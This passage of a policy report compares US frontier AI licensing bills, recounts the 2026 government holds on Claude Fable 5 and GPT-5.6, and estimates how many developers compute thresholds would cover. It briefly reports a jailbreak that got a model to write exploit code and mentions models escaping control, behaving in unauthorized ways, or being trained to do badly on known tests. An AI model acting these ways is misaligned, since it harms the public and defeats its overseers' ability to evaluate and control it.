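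The bill is best understood as preparation for a possible license. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and "licensing requirements". The program would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. It would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Opponents of licensing may dislike this direction, but Congress would have to pass another law to require a license.

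According to the National Law Review, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a much broader proposal, would also require developers to take part in the Energy Department's evaluations before deployment, as well as require bias audits and set rules for the design of online platforms.

### Orders against a particular model

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow a developer to release its model unless the government finds a reason to stop the release.

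FRONTIER covers general-purpose models above 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into tiers by size. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, describing the model's capabilities, intended uses and risks. A developer is "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register with the government. The "very large" tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and developers in it must also retain an independent verifier.

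A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory with no product could spend $20 billion on research and stay there. Anthropic's June framework avoids this problem by covering companies with either high revenue or high research spending.

FRONTIER requires a license for verifiers, not developers. To get one, a verifier must convince the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It then assesses whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the Act defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The department must revoke the license if a model the verifier passed turns out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a strong reason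 to be careful. They cannot stop a release, but they must refer any imminent catastrophic risk they find to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or use inside the company, but the standard is high. The risk of a catastrophe must be "present or impending". The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed to it in one of several listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

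The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes two kinds of order that could stop a model. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days, while a final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. Used in sequence, they could stop a model for 135 days, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew the ban. The summary mentions no limit on renewals. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

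FRONTIER limits how long officials' decisions last, whereas the time limit in S. 5616 applies to how long officials may take to reach a decision.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that FRONTIER lets the government see much more than it can act on. Developers must report several kinds of incident that have not yet harmed anyone, including the theft of a model's weights, but the Secretary can issue an order only when a catastrophe threatens. Under the Act, these orders are also the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on such grounds.

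Anthropic's draft uses similar numbers to define a catastrophe, but a judge would have to rule before the ban took effect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and that the court would defer to neither. He attributes this caution to how the executive branch has treated Anthropic.

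Evaluators would register with Commerce, but the department could not set standards for them, and they could certify themselves. A laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". FRONTIER's licensing rules address that risk directly, but they give officials more control over who may evaluate a model.

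Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than he suggests, since Commerce would be in court to prove that danger. His objection about state law is more serious. Both FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft would override state safety laws such as SB 53, but Anthropic's would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that blocking a dangerous model would probably become harder than it is today. Anthropic has since said that its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it will rewrite it.

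The draft also gives the government less power than some options in the company's June framework. One of those options would let an agency act on a significant risk, while the draft, as Stanciuc describes it, requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. Hashim does say the draft is better than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

### One uncertain case under five texts

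The bills differ most in practice when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion training a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Tests suggest that the model could help a novice with several steps in making a pathogen. Experts disagree about how much the model adds to what a determined person could find in a library, and nobody has evidence that an attack is coming.

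Under the Responsible AI Act, the laboratory would have to persuade an auditor and then the federal office, so the doubt would count against release. Under S. 5616, it could release the model, but the under secretary could ban it after deciding that the safeguards were too weak. Under S. 2938, the laboratory would receive a report, and its managers would decide whether to release the model. A FRONTIER order would be difficult to defend because the Secretary would have to show that the danger was present or impending. A ban would be even less likely under Anthropic's draft because Commerce would have to convince a judge of the same thing before stopping the model.

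The best result depends largely on whether one considers it worse to release a dangerous model or to hold back a harmless one. The common industry complaint about waiting for permission applies directly to the Responsible AI Act. It applies to S. 5616 only if the Secretary of Commerce adds a waiting period, and to S. 2938 only if participating means completing the tests. It has little force against FRONTIER or Anthropic's draft, although a developer could still object to the orders themselves.

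A narrow bill could also become a broad one if officials could lower its thresholds. The congressional bills guard against this. S. 5616 allows the Commerce Department only to recommend a new definition to Congress. S. 2938 allows the Secretary of Energy to propose one, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a resolution approving it. FRONTIER lets officials raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. These clauses reassure small developers, but they also mean that if better methods produced an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

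### Status in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals. S. 5616 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, about two weeks after Romney introduced it. CAIP's Act is model legislation, and Anthropic's text is a discussion draft that the company is still revising.

The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly about the dangers of their products. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," the senators wrote. They were still promoting the September 2025 text of the bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week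 election recess.

Obernolte introduced FRONTIER on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the same month by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would also rely on emergency orders. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the bill would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take emergency action.

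The Senate's main negotiations have been harder to assess, because the negotiators published no text in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized Reuters' reporting on talks between Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. That would shift part of the burden of proof to the company. It would also create a license if the company had to wait for the secretary to consider the proof before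 releasing its model.

The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two sides had not agreed on a bill. Any markup, where a committee amends and votes on a bill, would have to wait until the lame duck period between the election and the new Congress.

In October, a House Democrat released draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

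Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. S. 2938, FRONTIER and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if they are not law when this Congress ends on January 3, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Lieu had already proposed that a Democratic House create a bipartisan select committee on AI, Solender reported.

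## What happened when the US government held back models in 2026

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration held back two companies' new models. It barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led the company to withdraw the model for everyone, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers. These episodes are the closest the United States has come to trying out prior approval for frontier models.

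### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a license before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

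The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same day, said the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into finding several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

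Anthropic denied that this was dangerous. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own, much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though Amazon and the government both knew the technique and could repeat the test. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours. Taking part in those tests gave Anthropic no legal protection three days after release.

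### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security explained that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that applying one to the mere use of an AI model was unprecedented.

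*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, found the legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter applied to all foreign nationals and identified no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

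Neither provision settles whether letting people use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model's code or weights. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But ordinary software carries a similar risk, because engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the finished program, and the rules still don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so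 badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all".

The procedure was also in dispute. In a letter of June 18 published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

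### How the hold ended

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. However, the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

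Researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after this change. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led to the order.

The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

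Anthropic announced several commitments at the same time. It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, quickly report serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. The company described these as a mix of existing practice and new proposals, and did not call them conditions for lifting the controls. But it had just lost its best product for 18 days and had strong reasons to volunteer, so the commitments may not have differed much from conditions.

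Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks, because governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily someone could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure.

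### The executive order and its secret framework

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified benchmark. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before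 the release to partners.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A White House official later cited the order as a ban on such requirements, but the clause only stops officials from relying on this section to create one. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce claimed to be using one of those powers when it required an export license for Fable 5.

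The agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. The White House announced that they had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). After a meeting with large technology companies, some details came out, including a plan to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

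In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration then declined to produce key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

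There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark classified, because developers could train their models to do badly on a test they had seen. This doesn't justify hiding the procedure, because a developer could know who decides, how long a review may take and how to contest the result without learning anything about the test questions.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had not planned to restrict GPT-5.6 until the White House asked it to, according to a Politico report summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. Techopedia wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. The administration was worried about security, and Fortune (2026) linked its request to the hacking abilities of recent models.

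On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the strongest version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. The company accepted the restriction as the best route to a wider release, but argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman said more bluntly, in a post quoted by DesignRush, that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers."

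CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the company had the administration's "green light". OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official disputed the source's description in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies."

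The official may have been technically right, since OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, appears to have received a request rather than an order. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best model off the market within hours, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order. The choice of customers was also hard to understand. About 20 organizations got GPT-5.6 on the same day that more than 100 regained Mythos 5, and DesignRush noted that nobody had explained either number.

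### Were releases "regularly" blocked?

In August, ARI complained about "unspecified criteria" and claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases. The named cases support the complaint about criteria better than the claim about frequency.

| Dates in 2026 | Model | Action | Stated ground | Length of government hold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12–30 | Claude Fable 5 | Commerce required a license for access by foreign nationals; Anthropic disabled the model for everyone | National security, without details | 18 days | Public access returned July 1, with a new classifier |
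| June 12–30 | Claude Mythos 5 | The same order | The same | 14 days for the first US organizations, 18 for the order itself | Access returned in stages |
| June 26–July 9 | GPT-5.6 | The administration asked for a limited release | Security concerns | 13 days | General release after CAISI testing |
| June to at least mid-July | Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google missed its expected launch date | Google said testing was continuing | None shown | Still unreleased in mid-July |
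| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI delayed its own model | Its researchers' security concerns | None; the company's decision | OpenAI held the model back |

Google told reporters that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government", according to eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target*. That could suggest officials were involved in the delay, but Bloomberg's sources blamed the model's performance, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*. The reason for the September delay is clearer, because OpenAI's head of safety systems said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorized behavior, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

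That leaves two government interventions, both in June, and both ended more than three weeks before ARI published its claim. One withdrew a model already on sale. "Regularly" therefore looks like an overstatement, although a secret review could include delays that neither side has disclosed. "Unspecified criteria" is fair, because Anthropic received no detailed reasons in writing and OpenAI said that it and the government were working before officials had finished more concrete standards.

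### Two readings of the same events

Neither intervention had a published standard, a statutory deadline or an ordinary appeals process. The 18 and 13 days are therefore poor predictors of how long a license would take. Senior officials were dealing with one company at a time. A licensing office with a queue of applications might be slower, or it might be faster if developers knew in advance what evidence to send.

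The Fable 5 case also resembles a recall more than a refused license. Officials acted on a weakness they learned about after release, despite earlier testing. A license review in May could easily have missed it too, so a licensing law would still need rules for problems found after approval. GPT-5.6 is the better comparison because officials intervened before the general release.

These events give opponents of prior approval a strong argument. Officials took a commercial product away from hundreds of millions of people over what may have been a minor flaw, and decided which customers could use another product. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Written limits did little to restrain officials. Ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any new licensing requirement, Commerce relied on a rule about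 military intelligence to restrict ordinary chatbot users. Officials willing to read existing law that broadly might read a narrow licensing bill just as broadly.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI drew the opposite conclusion. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called the Fable 5 decision "a de facto licensing regime" and argued that, even if the decision was justified, the government had improvised it from unsuitable powers and given the company no due process. He wanted Congress to write proper rules. On the day it received the letter, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

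Under ARI's proposed rules for emergency orders, which include a 72-hour limit, officials would have had to take the Fable 5 case to court by the evening of June 15 and support it with substantial evidence. Anthropic says the government at first offered it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Bullock's argument is stronger on the risk of sudden orders like this. If Congress rejects every licensing bill, Commerce will still have the export laws it used in June, and developers will remain exposed unless a court or Congress rules out such orders. But a licensing bill would not remove the risk by itself, because a company could get a license from the new agency and then receive another sudden order from Commerce. To prevent this, the bill would need to make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over catastrophic risk, as the FRONTIER Act does for its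 emergency orders, and state expressly that officials cannot use the export laws to bypass it.

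## Who would be covered: testing the claim that licensing hurts small firms

Applying for a license takes lawyers, safety tests, security paperwork and staff to answer the agency's questions, and few of these cost less for a small company. A start-up with one model and 18 months of cash cannot spread the expense over several models, as a laboratory with billions in revenue can. Waiting for a license also hurts the start-up more, because it pays salaries and computing bills while earning nothing. University researchers have no revenue at all. If enough start-ups and researchers give up, the largest firms face fewer rivals and have good reason to welcome the rule. This is the strongest form of the objection IBM raised in 2023, and the economic reasoning is sound.

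Whether the claim that licensing hurts small firms applies to a particular bill depends on how many and which companies have to file. "Small firm" can mean a twelve-person company adapting someone else's model, or a new laboratory with a billion dollars from investors and no product. A bill can exempt the adapter completely and still burden the new laboratory.

### Counting models and developers

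No public list shows every model above each threshold, but figures from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, allow a rough count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 operations in May 2025. Around the same time, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and named 22 more that might also exceed that threshold.

These figures are 18 months old. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, or about elevenfold over 18 months, which is roughly one order of magnitude. If compute grew as fast across the rest of the field, the number of models above 10^24 today should be close to the number above 10^23 then, or about 320. By the same reasoning, about 33 models should now be above 10^26. Epoch AI's forecast, from a more detailed model, was around 30 by the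 start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Both estimates draw on the same data, so their agreement is only a check on the arithmetic.

The true number of models above 10^26 could be lower. The 2025 list included only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and marked the estimate for Claude as speculative. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) noted that few companies had publicly disclosed passing that threshold, though the firm expected more within a year. The largest training run of known size is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26, hardly more than Grok-3's. Either laboratories now publish too little for anyone to estimate their runs, or they are using their computing power for other things.

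A license binds developers, so the number of companies matters more than the number of models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on the 2025 list, and five of them (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) made 23. Those five are also the leading developers whose computing power Epoch AI tracks today. A reasonable estimate is therefore that 5 to 12 developers are above 10^26. Some are Chinese, and an American license would affect them only if they offered their models in the United States.

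A threshold of 10^24 FLOP could cover start-ups. If the ratio of models to developers stayed the same, the 320 models above it would come from somewhat more than 100 developers. Training at 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of dollars in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so a run a tenth that size would have cost a few million, which a start-up can afford after one good funding round. Models trained at 10^24 FLOP are also far from the frontier, since Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation.

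The $1 billion threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision would also cover few companies, whether it applies to the cost of one model or to a company's yearly spending. In September 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of the most advanced models in the hundreds of millions of dollars and found that such costs were growing 2.4 times a year. If one of those models cost $350 million, a successor on the same trend would cost about $1 billion today, and only a handful of companies could pay for it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A company spending a tenth as much would reach the yearly threshold in about three months. The other four leading developers probably pass it too.

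| Trigger | Where it appears | Models today | Developers today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 2024 Act, medium tier | About 320 | Somewhat over 100 |
| 10^26 operations | S. 5616, S. 2938, FRONTIER's lowest tier | About 30 (range 10 to 80) | 5 to 12 |
| $1 billion in training spending | Responsible AI Act | A handful, if counted per model | About 5 |
| $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years | FRONTIER, large developers | Not applicable | Between 5 and 12 |
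| $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years | FRONTIER, very large developers | Not applicable | About 5 |

The estimate for FRONTIER's top tier comes from *Congress moves at tech pace*. The range for large developers follows from the rows around it, because every very large developer also counts as a large developer, and every large developer must have trained a model above 10^26.

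Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of FRONTIER, said its spending tests limit it to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte). The tests do keep the upper tiers small, but the lowest tier has no spending test. Start-ups stay out of that tier only because 10^26 operations currently cost too much for them.

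### How long the coverage stays narrow

That cost is falling. Epoch AI's median forecast is 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. At the 2025 ratio of nearly three models per developer, 235 models would mean about 85 developers. That estimate is probably too high, because the same companies keep adding models, but even half that number would include companies that nobody now considers frontier laboratories.

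GPT-4 was the first model to pass the 10^25 level, in March 2023, and the start-ups Inflection and Mistral followed within a year. If 10^26 follows the same pattern, a fixed threshold there will probably cover well-funded start-ups next and ordinary software companies some years later.

The number of filings could grow faster than the number of models. Epoch AI counts a base model and the versions built from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. A bill that treats each substantially changed version as a new model would produce more applications than the forecast implies.

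Epoch AI expects about 11 of the new models in 2030 to exceed a threshold set at a tenth of the computation of the largest run. The 235 models are a running total, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a threshold that moved with the largest run would clearly cover far fewer companies than one fixed at 10^26.

The 2024 Act's other trigger, a score of 80 percent on any listed benchmark, became outdated even faster. In early 2024, a little above 80 percent was about the best any model could score on standard tests of general knowledge. By that December, Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scored about 85 percent on MMLU, the best known of those tests. Training it on roughly 10 trillion word fragments took about 8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per fragment. That is slightly below the Act's threshold for medium concern.

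Nobody appears to have counted how many of the 320 or so models above 10^24 would score 80 percent today. Most of the general-purpose ones probably would on tests of that generation, since a model below that threshold could do it two years ago. Epoch AI also found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the slowest rate, running a model with April 2024 abilities would cost about 350 times less now.

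This could be serious for a start-up, which would have to stop and apply for permits after spending a few million dollars on a general-purpose model. The fast track would help only if its product were on the list of harmless uses. It is unclear whether officials could use the agency's yearly review to remove a trigger simply because ordinary models now met it.

### Why training compute tells regulators less each year

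Compute thresholds also miss models that they were supposed to catch, for three reasons that have little to do with one another.

Training is getting cheaper through designs such as "mixture of experts", in which each input passes through only part of the model and so requires fewer calculations. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* describes several such designs, including one from Google DeepMind that matched ordinary models after training on less than a sixth as much text. More computation also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

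Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model trains on the answers of a large "teacher", gives a developer another way to keep a model below the threshold. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warns that a company could train a large teacher and then release a student that has nearly the same abilities but falls outside the law. The company would still be a frontier developer under California's SB 53 because it trained the teacher, but it would not owe a transparency report on the student, the model the public would use.

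Developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by running it longer on each question. That computation happens after training, so it doesn't count toward any of these thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might outperform one trained with 10^26 if its users are willing to pay for the extra computation.

This helps small firms at first, because a start-up that gets close to the frontier cheaply needs no license. But if legislators respond by lowering the threshold far enough to cover every efficient and dangerous model, they would also cover hundreds of efficient and harmless ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just below a threshold to avoid regulation, and so release less reliable models. That is a real risk if compliance is expensive, but a laboratory would be unlikely to weaken its best product to avoid publishing a report.

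### Better places to draw the line

California law contains a useful checklist for choosing a threshold. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the department's yearly review of SB 53's definitions, which considers whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can check it. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

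A minimum training cost does well on these points. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. Because the bill used market prices, a company with its own chips couldn't avoid coverage by reporting a low internal cost. A cost floor also exempts more models automatically as computing gets cheaper. If a run costs $300 million today and prices fall by 30 percent a year, the same run would cost about $72 million after four years, and the developer would be exempt. The drawback is that a dangerous model could also become cheap enough to be exempt.

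FRONTIER instead adds up a company's AI spending over three years, so a laboratory can't avoid coverage by splitting its work into several training runs. The definition published by the U.S. House of Representatives includes spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below the $1 billion threshold would move closer to it by testing its models more thoroughly. A sponsor could easily prevent this by excluding those two categories.

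Revenue is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger. The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto warned against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies can build risky models and large ones from other industries may only be experimenting with AI. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliates, "potentially including major investors". A start-up with a rich backer might therefore count as a large developer. FRONTIER defines affiliates by control, which should exclude an investor with a minority stake.

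Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but a developer can't know a model's score before training it, and as the 80 percent trigger shows, a fixed score can lose its meaning within a year. Such tests would work better as a second stage, after a cost floor has excluded small developers. In a related arrangement, the European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risks, lets a developer argue that its model does not, and allows the European Commission to add models below that threshold.

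Legislators can also let officials adjust the threshold. FRONTIER requires a review at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after officials publish it. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, it would increase 25-fold between reviews held two years apart. *Congress moves at tech pace* proposes letting officials lower the compute threshold instead of raising it, so that the law can still cover models that are trained more efficiently. A power to lower the threshold would be dangerous for start-ups if officials could not also raise it.

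The June 2024 version of SB 1047 handled this conflict better than any of the federal bills. From 2027, a state office could have changed the threshold for training operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum training cost for newly trained models. Officials could therefore have lowered the operations threshold to cover more efficient models without covering a company that spent $5 million on training.

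### Companies that adapt a covered model

Many start-ups never train a large model but fine-tune one they have downloaded. Whether a bill reaches them depends on whose computation counts.

Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. SB 53 counts the computation used in a model's original training together with any used in fine-tuning. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and that model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. It might not be able to find out, since Alibaba has not disclosed how much computation it used to train Qwen.

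Airbnb would have a good defense under SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Alibaba, not Airbnb, carried out the original training. FRONTIER has no equivalent phrase. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using" the required computing power, but its definition of a frontier model includes fine-tuning that a developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Alder, the radiology start-up from the earlier example, could probably argue that it did not use 10^26 operations itself. But a twelve-person company would not want to test that argument in court when the penalty for a missing transparency report could reach $1 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

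The bill could settle the matter with one sentence stating that a developer that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if its own training costs more than a stated amount. SB 1047 eventually had such a rule, which covered fine-tuning only above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). Alder's 10^21 operations are one thirty-thousandth of that compute threshold.

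Curl points out that exempting everyone who builds on open-weight models would leave out some companies, such as makers of coding assistants, that release products close to the frontier. Curl would count all the computation behind a model but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would exclude Airbnb, but a start-up whose whole business is AI still couldn't be sure whether it was covered. It could tell more easily under a dollar floor.

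### Companies that buy access

Far more start-ups rent a model from a laboratory than adapt one, and licensing could affect them through its price or its availability.

Licensing should raise prices only slightly. Suppose a laboratory with $5 billion in annual revenue spends $10 million a year on licensing. If it passed on the whole cost, its prices would rise by 0.2 percent, and a start-up that spends $1 million a year on access would pay $2,000 more.

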